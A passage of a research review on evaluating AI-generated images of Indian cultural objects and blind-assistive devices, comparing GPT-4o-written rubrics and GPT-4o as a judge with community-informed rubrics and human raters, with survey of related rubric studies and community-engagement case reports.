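The language model's worst rubric was the one for the braille notetaker. It required the device to have a screen and resemble an electronic notepad, although a real notetaker is a slim box with no pen. Johnson and colleagues call both features inaccessible to blind users and uncharacteristic of notetakers. The community-informed rubric rejects devices that look like laptops or calculators with a screen.

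Other criteria in GPT-4o's rubric were accurate but vague. They required rows of raised dots and either a QWERTY keyboard or "braille input keys." Neither criterion would help a sighted grader reject dots that do not form braille cells, or a keyboard with five keys on each side of the space bar.

For the mridangam, GPT-4o listed the barrel shape, the two heads, the straps and the animal skin. It left out the black disc, the difference in size between the heads and the drum's horizontal position, and it allowed "minimal decorative carvings." One of its six criteria ruled out electrified components, which the community-informed rubric does not mention. The main faults in the images that the researchers later tested were the missing disc, which most models left out, and decoration on the body, which GPT Image-1 often added. A grader who relied on GPT-4o's rubric could easily have missed both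 faults.

GPT-4o's rubric for pallanguzhi was mostly accurate, but it required exactly two rows of seven pits. Community members said the number of pits in a row can vary from five to seven, and their rubric also accepts three rows. GPT-4o seems to have turned a correct description of one kind of board into a requirement for all boards. Most written descriptions may give seven as the number, since DALL·E 3 also specified two rows of seven when it rewrote the researchers' prompt.

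GPT-4o's criteria came closest to the community's for the Kasavu sari. They included the white or cream cloth, the golden border and the traditional drape, which all match the community-informed rubric. But they also allowed silk, while participants were clear that the fabric must be cotton. The last criterion was that the presentation "respects cultural context and dignity," so graders would still have to decide for themselves what counts as respectful.

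The guide cane rubric correctly described a long, slender, mostly white stick with a tip, but it required a red band and did not require a straight handle. A white walking stick with a comfortable curved handle and a red band could therefore pass, while a plain white guide cane would fail.

GPT-4o's criteria for the snake boat covered the general shape and the crew's traditional clothes, but not the seating in pairs or the single paddle for each rower. The researchers also faulted the criteria for omitting the straight, pointed stern, but GPT-4o may have been right on this point because the community-informed rubric seems to have the two ends reversed. GPT-4o's criteria required a curved, pointed prow, which fits Kerala Tourism's explanation of the boat's name.

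### Ornament and scenery

GPT-4o's criteria sometimes require decoration, while the community's often forbid it. Johnson and colleagues note this difference only for the drum. The wider pattern in the table is this report's interpretation of their published rubrics.

| Object | GPT-4o's rubric | Community-informed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Pallanguzhi | Requires cultural motifs on the board or around it | No criterion on decoration |
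| Chundan Vallam | Requires decoration, such as flags or cloth | Requires a plain bow |
| Mridangam | Allows minimal carvings | Forbids detailed patterns on the body |
| Kasavu sari | No criterion on decoration beyond the border | Forbids heavy embellishment |
| Guide cane | Forbids decoration | Forbids decorative stripes |
| Braille notetaker | No criterion on decoration | No criterion on decoration |

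GPT-4o's criteria also required a typical Kerala setting for the snake boat, such as backwaters or rivers. The community-informed rubric has no criterion on scenery. A rule that requires decoration would fail a photograph of a snake boat at practice, though the same boat may well carry flags at a festival.

DALL·E 3 made similar additions when it rewrote the researchers' short prompts. Its prompt for the pallanguzhi added carvings to the board, a glowing brass lamp beside it and a patterned cloth behind it. It also put the mridangam on an ornate gold and red cloth, the snake boat in front of coconut trees, and a vase of flowers near the sari. Under GPT-4o's pallanguzhi rubric, the carvings and lamp in an image made from that prompt would probably count as the required motifs, so the image would get credit for the kind of exaggeration that Indian focus groups had complained about.

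The phrase "cultural artifacts" in GPT-4o's instructions may have encouraged this, since a model could interpret it as a request for visible signs of culture. But under the same instructions, GPT-4o's rubric for the guide cane ruled out decoration. GPT-4o may associate decoration with Indian objects in particular, although six rubrics are too few to establish that.

The workshops may also have widened the contrast. Participants in India saw images made from DALL·E 3's elaborate prompts, so they had more reason to object to decoration than people who had seen only plain photographs. GPT-4o was shown no images, so its criteria were not a response to decoration in them.

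### Limits of the comparison

GPT-4o wrote only one rubric per object. Its answers vary between attempts, so a second rubric might have included the black disc or left out the screen. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may describe these objects more accurately.

The people who judged GPT-4o's criteria were on the team that wrote the competing rubrics. They knew the objects well, but they were likely to treat any departure from their own list as an error, as the example of the snake boat's prow suggests. An independent drummer or boat builder who did not know where each criterion came from would have been a fairer judge.

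Johnson and colleagues also did not score any images with GPT-4o's rubrics. The rubrics' wording shows that a correct image of a notetaker could fail, but not how often the two kinds of rubric would disagree. Leaving a fault out of a rubric matters more when many images have that fault, as most images of the disc do.

Some of the community's advantage may have come from seeing the images. For example, participants probably banned laptop-shaped notetakers partly because they saw pictures of laptops in the workshops. A fairer test would have shown GPT-4o the same pictures before asking it for criteria.

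### Experts, lay users and models

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of written answers, did show models the material. It compared criteria from ten experts, ten lay users and five language models, including GPT-4o. The experts were dietitians and mathematics teachers, and the lay users had previously received help from such professionals. Johnson and colleagues adapted their GPT-4o instructions from this study.

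Each person or model first read a request, such as one for advice about a breakfast cereal, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers written by language models and revised or added to their criteria.

The experts often set precise standards before seeing any answers. One dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20 percent of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10 percent of the daily values for fiber and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and nutrition fact listed. GPT-4o's criterion required "a detailed assessment" of added sugars, so an answer could meet it with almost any figure.

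On dietary information, the models averaged 10 criteria before seeing the answers, and the dietitians averaged 5. But the dietitians wanted answers to include follow-up questions, for instance about a person's eating history, and no model included such a criterion in the nutrition tasks. The models mostly restated the request in general terms. GPT-4o's "rows of raised dots" has the same weakness, since it names the right subject without the detail a grader needs.

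After seeing the answers, experts and lay users added criteria about errors and gaps, while the models still mostly described what the answers already contained. When one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian added a criterion against them, but the models did not. This suggests that GPT-4o might not have noticed the missing black disc even if it had been shown a set of drum images without it.

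The models' criteria sometimes required detail that experts did not want. One model's criterion required an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian did not want the term used at all. Another model's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps in solving an equation, but a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step so the student could try it.

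The human lists also changed in a less welcome way, because after reading the answers, all three groups wrote more criteria about features the answers happened to contain, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any output, then return to look for errors if there is time. Johnson and colleagues instead had participants discuss images before listing what mattered.

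People who list criteria before seeing any images are less likely to base them on the images, but few would think to write that a snake boat must not look like a ferry. Asking for a list before people see the images and again afterwards would capture both kinds of criteria and show which ones the images had prompted.

The study used simple instructions and models from 2024. The researchers did not test whether the experts' criteria led to more accurate grades. Later studies have tested this for text, with newer models.

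### Tests with newer models

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of written answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators wrote a short yes-or-no rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Models then had to pick the better answer in each pair, where guessing would be right half the time. They did this with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the annotators' rubric.

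| Model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The same model graded the answers in every column, so the large improvement in the last column comes from better criteria. The gap is probably smaller in everyday use, because the researchers picked pairs that were hard to judge, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

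Many of the missing criteria covered needs that the request only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even if the request doesn't mention them. Similarly, "braille" implies that the reader will use touch, but GPT-4o still wrote a criterion requiring a display for visual feedback.

The models also wrote more strict but unnecessary rules, such as the requirement for exactly seven pits. Zhang and colleagues found that such rules made up 13.7 percent of the model-written criteria they examined and 8.4 percent of the human-written ones.

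Having a model write more rubrics for each request did not help much. With GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 48.0 percent with 4 rubrics and 46.8 percent with 32. This is indirect evidence that the faults in GPT-4o's rubrics for cultural objects were not due only to chance in a single attempt.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, warns that a poor rubric can do more harm than having none. Every model in the *RubricBench* table did slightly better with its own rubric than without one, so the overall results there do not show this harm. But a single false criterion can be very damaging under an all-or-nothing rule. A grader with no rubric might accept a correct notetaker that would fail GPT-4o's rubric.

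Better methods of generating rubrics can close much of the gap. On the same test, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 60.3 percent using rubrics it wrote itself, about the same as the older models. But rubrics produced by the paper's automatic method came within 0.3 points of human-written ones when both were used with the same judge. Human-written rubrics were still better at rare, high-stakes distinctions, such as when a model should refuse a request. The weakness therefore seems to come largely from simply asking a model for a list, as Johnson and colleagues did.

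It is unclear how far this progress extends to cultural objects. *RubricBench* covers chat, instructions, science, code and safety, and much more has been written about these subjects than about details of cultural objects, such as the shape of a snake boat's stern. *RubricArmor* (October 2026) still treats missing and vague criteria as problems to solve. Culture adds a further difficulty. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), experts wrote the criteria, but model judges still diverged from the experts on implicit cultural criteria.

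*RubricRAG* (2026) found that models wrote rubrics more like those of human experts when they were first given human-written rubrics for similar questions. The tests included health questions, but the same approach could make the workshop rubrics useful beyond their six objects. A model given the rule against wooden walking sticks might be more likely to write a rule against confusing another assistive device with a similar object. It might also copy a mistake, such as the five-foot length for a guide cane.

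### Correcting a machine draft

Johnson and colleagues suggest two ways to combine model-written rubrics with community knowledge. Developers could show a draft to a few community members and hold full workshops only if they find serious problems. Or they could ask a community to revise the draft instead of writing a rubric from scratch. Either would make it easier to cover thousands of objects, but the researchers tested neither.

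The main risk is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured it in an experiment with 410 paid online workers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations and chose which themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, applied to each. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model.

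In the main set of conversations, about 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 suggested matched the majority choice of workers who had not seen the suggestions. When workers could see them, this rose to between 81 and 87 percent. The effect persisted when workers were told that the suggestions came from AI. The number of excerpts labeled with the theme of basing decisions on data rose from 4 to 19, enough to change a reader's idea of what mattered to the people in the conversations.

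The suggestions did not save time, although the workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality. The suggestions made workers more confident, so a reviewer's confidence in a corrected draft is weak evidence that the draft is good.

The effect also made GPT-4 look more accurate than it was. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its labels scored 0.47 against those of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. The same could happen with images if GPT-4o drafted a rubric, community members approved it with few changes, and developers treated that approval as proof that GPT-4o understood the object.

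Community members may be less swayed by a draft than these workers were. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts and people with ties to a community might respond differently. Choosing labels from a fixed list also differs from revising criteria for an object one uses every day.

People probably correct some kinds of fault in a draft better than others. A blind person who uses a notetaker would almost certainly delete the mention of a screen. The phrase "rows of raised dots" is true, so the reviewer may accept it without realizing that a sighted grader needs to know how the dots form cells. The missing black disc is even harder to catch, because nothing in the draft would remind the reviewer of it. The raters who checked machine-written lists for Malakouti and colleagues may also have overlooked omissions, since they rarely reported any.

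It would be safer to ask community members for their own criteria before showing them the model's draft. They could then add anything useful they had forgotten, such as the snake boat's pointed prow. The draft would save less work this way, because people would still have to start with a blank page. A few questions could make that easier, such as how people use the object, what they confuse it with, and which real versions a strict rule would exclude.

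## Tests of rubrics applied by software and by outsiders

The rubrics had reproduced most of the workshop votes, but on images that had helped shape the rubrics. For a harder test, Johnson and colleagues generated 300 new images, 50 of each object. For each object, the researcher who had led its workshops (the facilitator) scored the images by hand. GPT-4o, acting as a model judge, and a coauthor who had not worked with the participants then scored the same images.

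### Scores for five image generators

The facilitators passed 44 of the 300 images. Each percentage below covers ten images, except in the last column, where it covers fifty.

| Object | DALL·E 3 | Flux.1 Dev | GPT Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 0% | 90% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Braille notetaker | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
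| Pallanguzhi | 10% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Mridangam | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Kasavu sari | 20% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 12% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT Image-1, the newest of the five models, produced 29 of the 44 acceptable images, and Flux produced none in 60 attempts. The results for any one model and object are rough, because a model that draws an acceptable sari one time in five would produce none in a batch of ten about 11 percent of the time.

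The models also received different prompts. GPT Image-1 and DALL·E 3 were given only the object's name, as in "A photo of a guide cane," which DALL·E 3 expands automatically. Flux and the two Stable Diffusion models did so badly with names alone that the researchers gave them longer descriptions. For the Indian objects, these were rewritten prompts like those used to generate the workshop images. Those prompts conflict with the rubrics in places. For example, the published prompt for the pallanguzhi includes "vibrant, colorful seeds or shells," while the rubric specifies cowrie shells or tamarind seeds, which are brown.

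The fairest comparison is therefore between the two OpenAI models, which received the same short prompts. GPT Image-1 produced 29 acceptable images and DALL·E 3 produced 7, so GPT Image-1's lead is probably real, but its margin over the other three models is harder to judge.

The zero for the snake boat is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. Only one of the fifty boats met the criterion on the stern, which seems to confuse the two ends of the boat. Without that criterion, as many as 19 boats might have passed. The other 31 would still have failed because they looked like houseboats, ferries or other passenger boats.

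Other results also depended on a single criterion. Of the 46 notetaker images that failed, 45 lacked valid braille cells. The nine pallanguzhi images that showed the right playing pieces all passed, and the rest would have failed on that criterion alone. The criterion says the pieces "can be" cowrie shells or tamarind seeds, which a reasonable grader might take to allow other kinds.

### GPT-4o as the judge

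The researchers ran GPT-4o five times per image, because its answers vary, and averaged the results. Its final labels matched the facilitators' on 78 to 88 percent of images, depending on the object.

Most of the images were bad, so a program that rejected every image would also have agreed with the facilitators most of the time.

| Object | Facilitator passed | GPT-4o passed | Agreement | Agreement if all rejected | Kappa |
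|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 0.27 |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | 0.14 |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Kasavu sari | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0 |

GPT-4o's judgments matched the facilitators' on 83 percent of the 300 images, compared with 85 percent for rejecting every image. GPT-4o did better than rejecting everything only on the guide cane. It tied on the sari and did worse on the other four objects.

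The last column is this report's calculation from the published rates. Cohen's kappa, the measure used earlier for the two people coding disability stereotypes, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = hg + (1-h)(1-g)$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $h$ and $g$ are the shares of images that the human and GPT-4o passed. For the notetaker, $h$ is 0.08 and $g$ is 0.20, so two judges who passed images at random at those rates would agree 75.2 percent of the time. The observed 82 percent is only about a quarter of the way from 75.2 percent to perfect agreement.

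The kappa of 0.67 for the cane is respectable, and the cane is the only object with enough acceptable images (twenty) for a decent test. The notetaker had four, so one more or fewer would change its kappa noticeably. The snake boat had none, so the test couldn't show whether GPT-4o would recognize a good one.

Kappa can also make a useful judge look poor when few images pass, so it helps to consider how GPT-4o would perform as a company's filter. In a typical run it would approve about 68 of the 300 images. The facilitators had rejected about 38 of those, including all eight or nine snake boats, so more than half of the approved images would be wrong. That is still better than the unfiltered set, in which 85 percent were wrong, and a person who knew the objects could check 68 images much faster than 300. However, the filter would also reject about 14 of the 44 good images.

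GPT-4o's scores also call for caution because two of the generators it judged were made by its own developer. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, recommends using a judge from a different model family than the generator, because models tend to favor output from their own family. Johnson and colleagues do not break down GPT-4o's agreement by generator, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o favored images from its developer's generators.

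### The faults it missed

GPT-4o was too lenient on every object except the pallanguzhi. The results for individual criteria show where the leniency came from.

| Fault, according to the facilitator | Images with the fault | Share that GPT-4o caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rowers not seated in pairs | 9 | 0% |
| Sari lacks the right color or gold border | 7 | 3% |
| Boat not long and narrow | 19 | 7% |
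| Deformed cane | 9 | 11% |
| Notetaker shaped like a calculator with a screen | 12 | 13% |
| Drum lacks the leather straps | 34 | 14% |
| Detailed patterns on the drum | 33 | 18% |
| Braille not in valid cells | 45 | 35% |
| Candy-cane stripes on the cane | 10 | 84% |
| Drum not lying on its side | 32 | 88% |
| Sari's pleats and drape not clearly shown | 38 | 90% |

For 45 of the 48 criteria, at least one image failed. GPT-4o missed more than half of the failures on 30 of those 45, though a few criteria had only one or two failures.

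Simple agreement rates conceal this. GPT-4o agreed with the facilitator about whether the cane was deformed in 84 percent of images, but mainly because 41 of the 50 canes were sound and GPT-4o approved nearly every cane. The researchers say GPT-4o judged the cane's color very well, with 98 percent agreement. But every cane in the set had some white on it, so the test didn't show whether GPT-4o would notice a cane with no white.

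Johnson and colleagues observe that many of the worst results involve shape or spatial arrangement. GPT-4o and the facilitator agreed only 39 percent of the time on whether an image contained valid braille. The facilitator found valid cells in 10 percent of the images, while GPT-4o found them in 66 percent. GPT-4o accepted rows of dots that no blind person could read.

Added decoration was the main fault in GPT Image-1's images of drums, but GPT-4o detected it in fewer than one in five of the images that had it. A developer who relied on the automatic scores could conclude that the drum images needed no more work.

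The judge missed many faults but still rejected 83 to 90 percent of the bad images, because bad images usually have several faults and under the all-or-nothing rule it has to catch only one. It can also reject a bad image for a fault that isn't there. In the snake boat images, the facilitator objected most often to the stern, but GPT-4o accepted 59 percent of the sterns. It rejected the bow in 76 percent of the images, including more than two thirds of those in which the facilitator considered the bow plain. The final label was usually right, but a developer who acted on GPT-4o's reasons would try to remove ornaments that the facilitator had not seen.

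### How errors add up over a long list

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a long list gives a judge more chances to go wrong, just as it gives an image more chances to fail. Suppose that a judge answers each criterion correctly 90 percent of the time and that its errors are independent. A perfect image of a notetaker, which has nine criteria, would pass with probability

$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

The judge would therefore reject three in five good images. An image with exactly one fault would pass only if the judge missed that fault and approved the other eight criteria, which has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.9^8$, or about 0.04. A judge that erred equally in both directions would be much too strict, and adding criteria would make it stricter.

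GPT-4o instead erred mostly toward approval. It approved all the sound canes, but also 89 percent of the deformed ones. Its errors were also not independent. If they had been, it would have passed a perfect notetaker only 16 percent of the time, which is the product of its success rates on notetakers that met each of the nine criteria. It passed the four perfect ones 65 percent of the time, perhaps because a well-drawn device is easier to recognize in every respect.

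For the pallanguzhi, the rule worked against good images. GPT-4o approved only 22 percent of the nine acceptable boards, probably because of the criterion on playing pieces. It recognized the right pieces in 27 percent of the images that had them, so it could not have passed more than about a quarter of the acceptable boards, however well it judged the other criteria.

One remedy would be to keep the rule but have a person assess the few criteria that the judge gets wrong most often, such as the one on braille cells.

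### A second person with the same rubric

Companies often pay raters who know little about the culture in an image. To see whether such a person could use the rubrics, Johnson and colleagues had a coauthor who had not worked with participants score the same images, then meet the facilitator to compare notes. These are the rates at which the two people gave the same final label:

| Object | Agreement between the two people | Agreement between facilitator and GPT-4o |
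|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 64% | 84% |
| Braille notetaker | 88% | 82% |
| Pallanguzhi | 92% | 78% |
| Mridangam | 94% | 84% |
| Kasavu sari | 94% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 100% | 83% |

The snake boat's perfect score means only that both people rejected all fifty images. *MERCI Cards* advises against counting such a result as perfect reliability, because a constant score carries no information, and recommends revising the criteria instead. The high rates for the notetaker, drum and sari have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Someone who rejected every notetaker image would have matched the facilitator 92 percent of the time, slightly more often than the second person did.

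The guide cane is the most informative case, and agreement on it was poor, at 64 percent. The second person's pass rate is unpublished, but whatever it was, kappa must lie between 0.12 and 0.35. GPT-4o, at 0.67, matched the facilitator's cane labels better than a human colleague using the same rubric did.

Some of the disagreement came from careless wording. Under the rubric, a cane "must have sections that are a white color," and one of the two took the plural literally and required at least two white sections. The facilitator had meant that one white section was enough. Changing the text to "at least one section" would probably resolve this.

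Other criteria depended on things the facilitator remembered but had not written down. The rubric for the Kasavu sari forbids "heavy embellishments," and the two people agreed about this on only 58 percent of the images. Workshop participants had accepted patterns woven into the gold border but objected to extra decoration on the body of the sari, and the facilitator scored the images accordingly. The second person had only the written criterion and read it as a ban on any embellishment. Similar disagreements arose over whether a cane's stripes were too decorative, whether a pallanguzhi looked too much like another board game and whether a boat was long and narrow enough.

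GPT-4o, which also had no record of the workshop, matched the facilitator on embellishment 80 percent of the time. The facilitator had found no heavy embellishment in 88 percent of the images, so marking every sari as free of it would have produced a higher match rate. The 80 percent result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o could identify heavy embellishment.

These disagreements also matter for interpreting GPT-4o's errors, because the "correct" label for each image is one person's reading of the rubric, informed by that person's memory of what participants said. No participant scored the new images, so nobody checked whether the facilitators remembered correctly. The test also can't separate the effect of missing the workshop from the effect of knowing less about the object.

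### Rewriting the criteria

Johnson and colleagues suggest clearer wording, example images, and written guidance on borderline cases. They expect that wording that people agree on would also help a model judge, but they did not test any of this. Their results suggest that such wording would help with some criteria much more than others.

"Heavy embellishments" is a good candidate for more specific wording. A criterion that forbade decoration on the body of the sari but allowed a patterned border would record what participants said, and graders who had not heard them could apply it.

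The criteria on materials have a different problem, because a picture often doesn't show what something is made of. GPT-4o agreed with the facilitator 46 percent of the time on the skin of the drumheads, and 56 percent each on the pallanguzhi's teakwood and the sari's cotton. The facilitators could not have been certain either. *PReMISE* (2026), which treats rubrics for language models as measuring instruments, has several models check each criterion before it is used, including whether a grader can answer it from the material provided. "Teakwood" would probably fail that check. Participants had said that the wood's color matters and that the boards are traditionally a deep brown, so the criterion could be deep brown wood instead, if participants agreed that it was close enough.

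*PReMISE* also checks that a criterion measures only one thing. The shape criterion for the mridangam covers its length, barrel form, tapering, two heads and the difference in their size. GPT-4o did fairly well on this criterion, with 88 percent agreement, but a developer cannot tell from a score of 0 which of these features to fix.

The braille criterion precisely specifies three or four rows and two columns, yet GPT-4o still got it wrong more often than right. More careful wording seems unlikely to help much if the judge cannot make out how the dots are arranged.

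Many of the rubrics' criteria are negative. To approve a cane, for example, the judge has to answer 1 to "No deformed canes," where 1 means that the fault is absent. Positive wording might be easier to follow, but an experiment with text suggests that judges may often disregard the criterion itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion in 1,000 health conversations and left the answer unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but the judges did so in only 17 to 32 percent of cases, depending on the model. The real figure could be somewhat higher, because a small language model wrote the reversed criteria and some may not have been true opposites. The judges may have been reacting largely to whether the answer seemed good in general. If image judges behave similarly, an attractive cane might pass almost regardless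 of the criterion.

### Changing how the judge works

Another option is to keep the criteria and change how the model applies them. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 3,486 judgments of whether a written answer met a single criterion. Models did better when they judged one criterion at a time than when they judged a whole checklist together. Reasoning before answering improved their results further. Johnson and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to judge the whole list at once, without giving an explanation.

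The study also suggests that GPT-4o was a weak choice of judge. On the harder cases, its balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on criteria that were met and on criteria that were not, was 56 percent, and guessing would score 50. Gemini 3 Pro reached 83 percent and OpenAI's o3 reached 85, although o3 had an advantage because it was one of the two models whose agreement determined the correct labels. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on deformed canes and on valid braille also comes to about 56 percent. Those criteria seem to have been about as hard for it as the difficult text cases, and newer models might do considerably better on them, although *RubricEval* contains no images.

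The evidence is mixed on whether examples help model judges. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that representative examples make model judges more consistent with people, while too much complexity makes them less consistent. *CuRe* concluded that Gemini 2.0 Flash needed real photographs of an artifact to judge images of it reliably. In *Jury Duty*, however, examples did not make the judges less lenient. Its six judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated images from American and Chinese settings from 1 to 5, and only 6 to 16 percent of their ratings were a 1 or a 2. The researchers then showed each judge five images with human ratings, one for each point on the scale. For the Chinese images, the share of low ratings did not rise, while the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points.

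These results may not conflict, because a photograph in *CuRe* shows what an object looks like, while an example in *Jury Duty* shows how much someone liked a different picture. For the notetaker, it seems worth trying a photograph of proper braille cells beside one of scattered dots, which would be more like the *CuRe* photographs.

### Newer judges and specially trained ones

Current models are much better than GPT-4o at some visual tasks. *InfoEdit* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to check edits to infographics, and both agreed with the majority of human graders on 91 to 93 percent of outputs. However, infographics are an easier test than images of cultural objects, because a grader needs no cultural knowledge to see whether a chart has moved.

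Where that knowledge is necessary, newer judges still do well for some communities and badly for others. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected 199 generated stories, each with four pictures, about people in five African communities managing diabetes. Nineteen people from those communities scored the stories from 0 to 100 for how well they fit local life. Five models, including GPT-5.5, also scored them, using the same scale and written guidance.

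The models' scores correlated closely with the community's for the Luo of western Kenya (0.82 to 0.89) and less closely for the Hausa of northern Nigeria (0.67 to 0.80). For the AmaXhosa of South Africa, no model's scores correlated reliably with the community's. The AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another about as well as the Luo raters did, so disagreement among them probably does not explain the result.

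For Xichangana speakers in Mozambique, the models' scores were 35 to 45 points too high. The community's average was 24.5, so the models gave fairly good ratings to work that people there considered inadequate. One participant complained that characters wore hats in a hospital, which is disrespectful, and another complained that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. However, GPT-5.5 scored the Kikuyu stories about 15 points too low, so no single correction would work for all five communities.

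*NormViz* (2026) may help explain why leniency is so common. It tested whether models could tell if a picture showed behavior that a culture values, behavior that it finds offensive, or neither. Three of the best models, including Gemini 3 Flash, scored 58 to 67 out of 100 at detecting valued behavior but only 14 to 54 at detecting offensive behavior. Similarly, when GPT-4o applied the rubrics, it recognized correct features far more reliably than faults.

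A judge can also be trained on cultural images. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) trained a small model on pairs of images from CulturalFrames, a public collection of generated images with human ratings that covers ten countries. The model matched people's preferences on 83.5 percent of pairs, compared with 72.5 percent for GPT-4o, and took about a fifth of a second per image. However, they had first removed the 9 percent of pairs with the closest human scores, where people were most likely to disagree. The model also returns only one number per image, so a developer would learn that one image of a notetaker is better than another but not that both lack readable braille.

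In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) used the same collection to test judges that pick the best of three or four images. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, chose images with an average human rating of 0.77 out of 1, barely above the 0.73 expected from random choice. It picked the first image 49 percent of the time, and its choice changed on 60 percent of prompts when Seo reordered the images.

Seo then tried keeping only the choices that stayed the same in all three orders. The small model's choices were clearly better than random on the 121 of 300 prompts that passed this filter, and slightly worse on the rest. Keeping only the choices on which a second, weaker model agreed left choices that were worse than random, probably because both models favored the images shown first. A larger version of Qwen had almost no bias toward the first image, and for that model the filter based on order mostly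 discarded good choices. Seo concludes that developers must retest such safeguards whenever they change the judge.

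## Case reports of longer or broader community involvement

The people whose comments became the rubrics' criteria met the researchers for at most two hours to discuss objects the researchers had already chosen. Other projects have given communities more time or a different task, such as collecting their own photographs or testing a definition written by researchers. These projects mostly deal with images of people and everyday scenes, where artifacts are only one part, and none produced a checklist like the one for the guide cane.

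### Three months with three organizations

For *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked with three disability organizations. One supports more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments in Kenya. The other two represent people with dwarfism, one with about 600 members in Kenya and one with more than 7,500 in the United States. Each organization signed a paid contract and provided a project lead, who worked on the project three days a week for three months. The researchers, all at Microsoft, built the software during the project and changed it as they learned what the leads needed.

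The researchers asked for good images instead of faults. They had earlier tested questions about a community's values on colleagues and got abstract answers such as "independence," which don't specify what a picture should contain. The leads therefore began with a *pinboard* of at least ten photographs. For each one, they explained why they had chosen it, what made it a good representation and what they wanted others to understand from it. The lead of the vision impairment organization chose a photograph of two smiling girls in school uniform using digital braille devices in front of shelves of bulky braille books. He wanted to counter the belief that such girls would not benefit from an education. He had trouble finding any picture online that avoided stereotypes such as the white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog.

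A good representation could include unpleasant experiences. The American lead described "separation staring," when people of average height gawk at someone with dwarfism. She said she would still feel validated if some generated images included it, because it is part of her community's history and present life. A criterion that banned staring as demeaning would exclude those images.

The next step was a magazine with a cover and five feature pages, each with one main picture and three supporting ones. To make it, the leads had to set priorities and think about how outsiders would see each picture. The American lead re-cropped a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism on a stage to include the audience, who were also members of the community, so that nobody would think the performers were being exploited. All three leads made work a theme. The American lead wanted to show people with dwarfism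 doing everyday jobs, while the lead of the Kenyan dwarfism organization emphasized leaders, such as a politician, alongside bartenders and tea pickers.

The leads then consulted their members in whatever way suited the organization. The vision impairment organization held a full-day workshop for 16 people, and the Kenyan dwarfism organization consulted 57 people, mostly in Swahili. The American organization consulted only board members and committee chairs. Its themes changed least after the consultation, and the vision impairment organization's changed most. The American themes may have been accurate already, but people who run an organization are also less likely to challenge its view of itself.

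### The blind farmers

The 16 people at the Kenyan workshop all lived in Nairobi and had formal jobs. Some worried that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes, but they also recognized that leaving such pictures out would ignore rural members. The lead proposed asking rural members what they wanted rather than letting the workshop decide. If the two sides still disagreed, he proposed holding another workshop to find "a broad compromise".

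A few weeks later, he traveled to rural areas and met many farmers with vision impairments. "When we were starting, we assumed visually impaired people didn't farm," he told the researchers. He added farming to the collection, which ended up with 13 photographs of it.

The people in Nairobi had debated how rural life would look to outsiders without knowing what blind people in rural areas did for a living. A rubric written at the end of that day could have included a criterion against farm scenes, and the group's agreement would have made the criterion look well founded. The extra months gave the lead time to discover the mistake. However, a single workshop that included a few farmers might also have revealed it, so the case supports choosing participants carefully as much as it supports spending more time.

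### Photographs, prompts and a stepping stool

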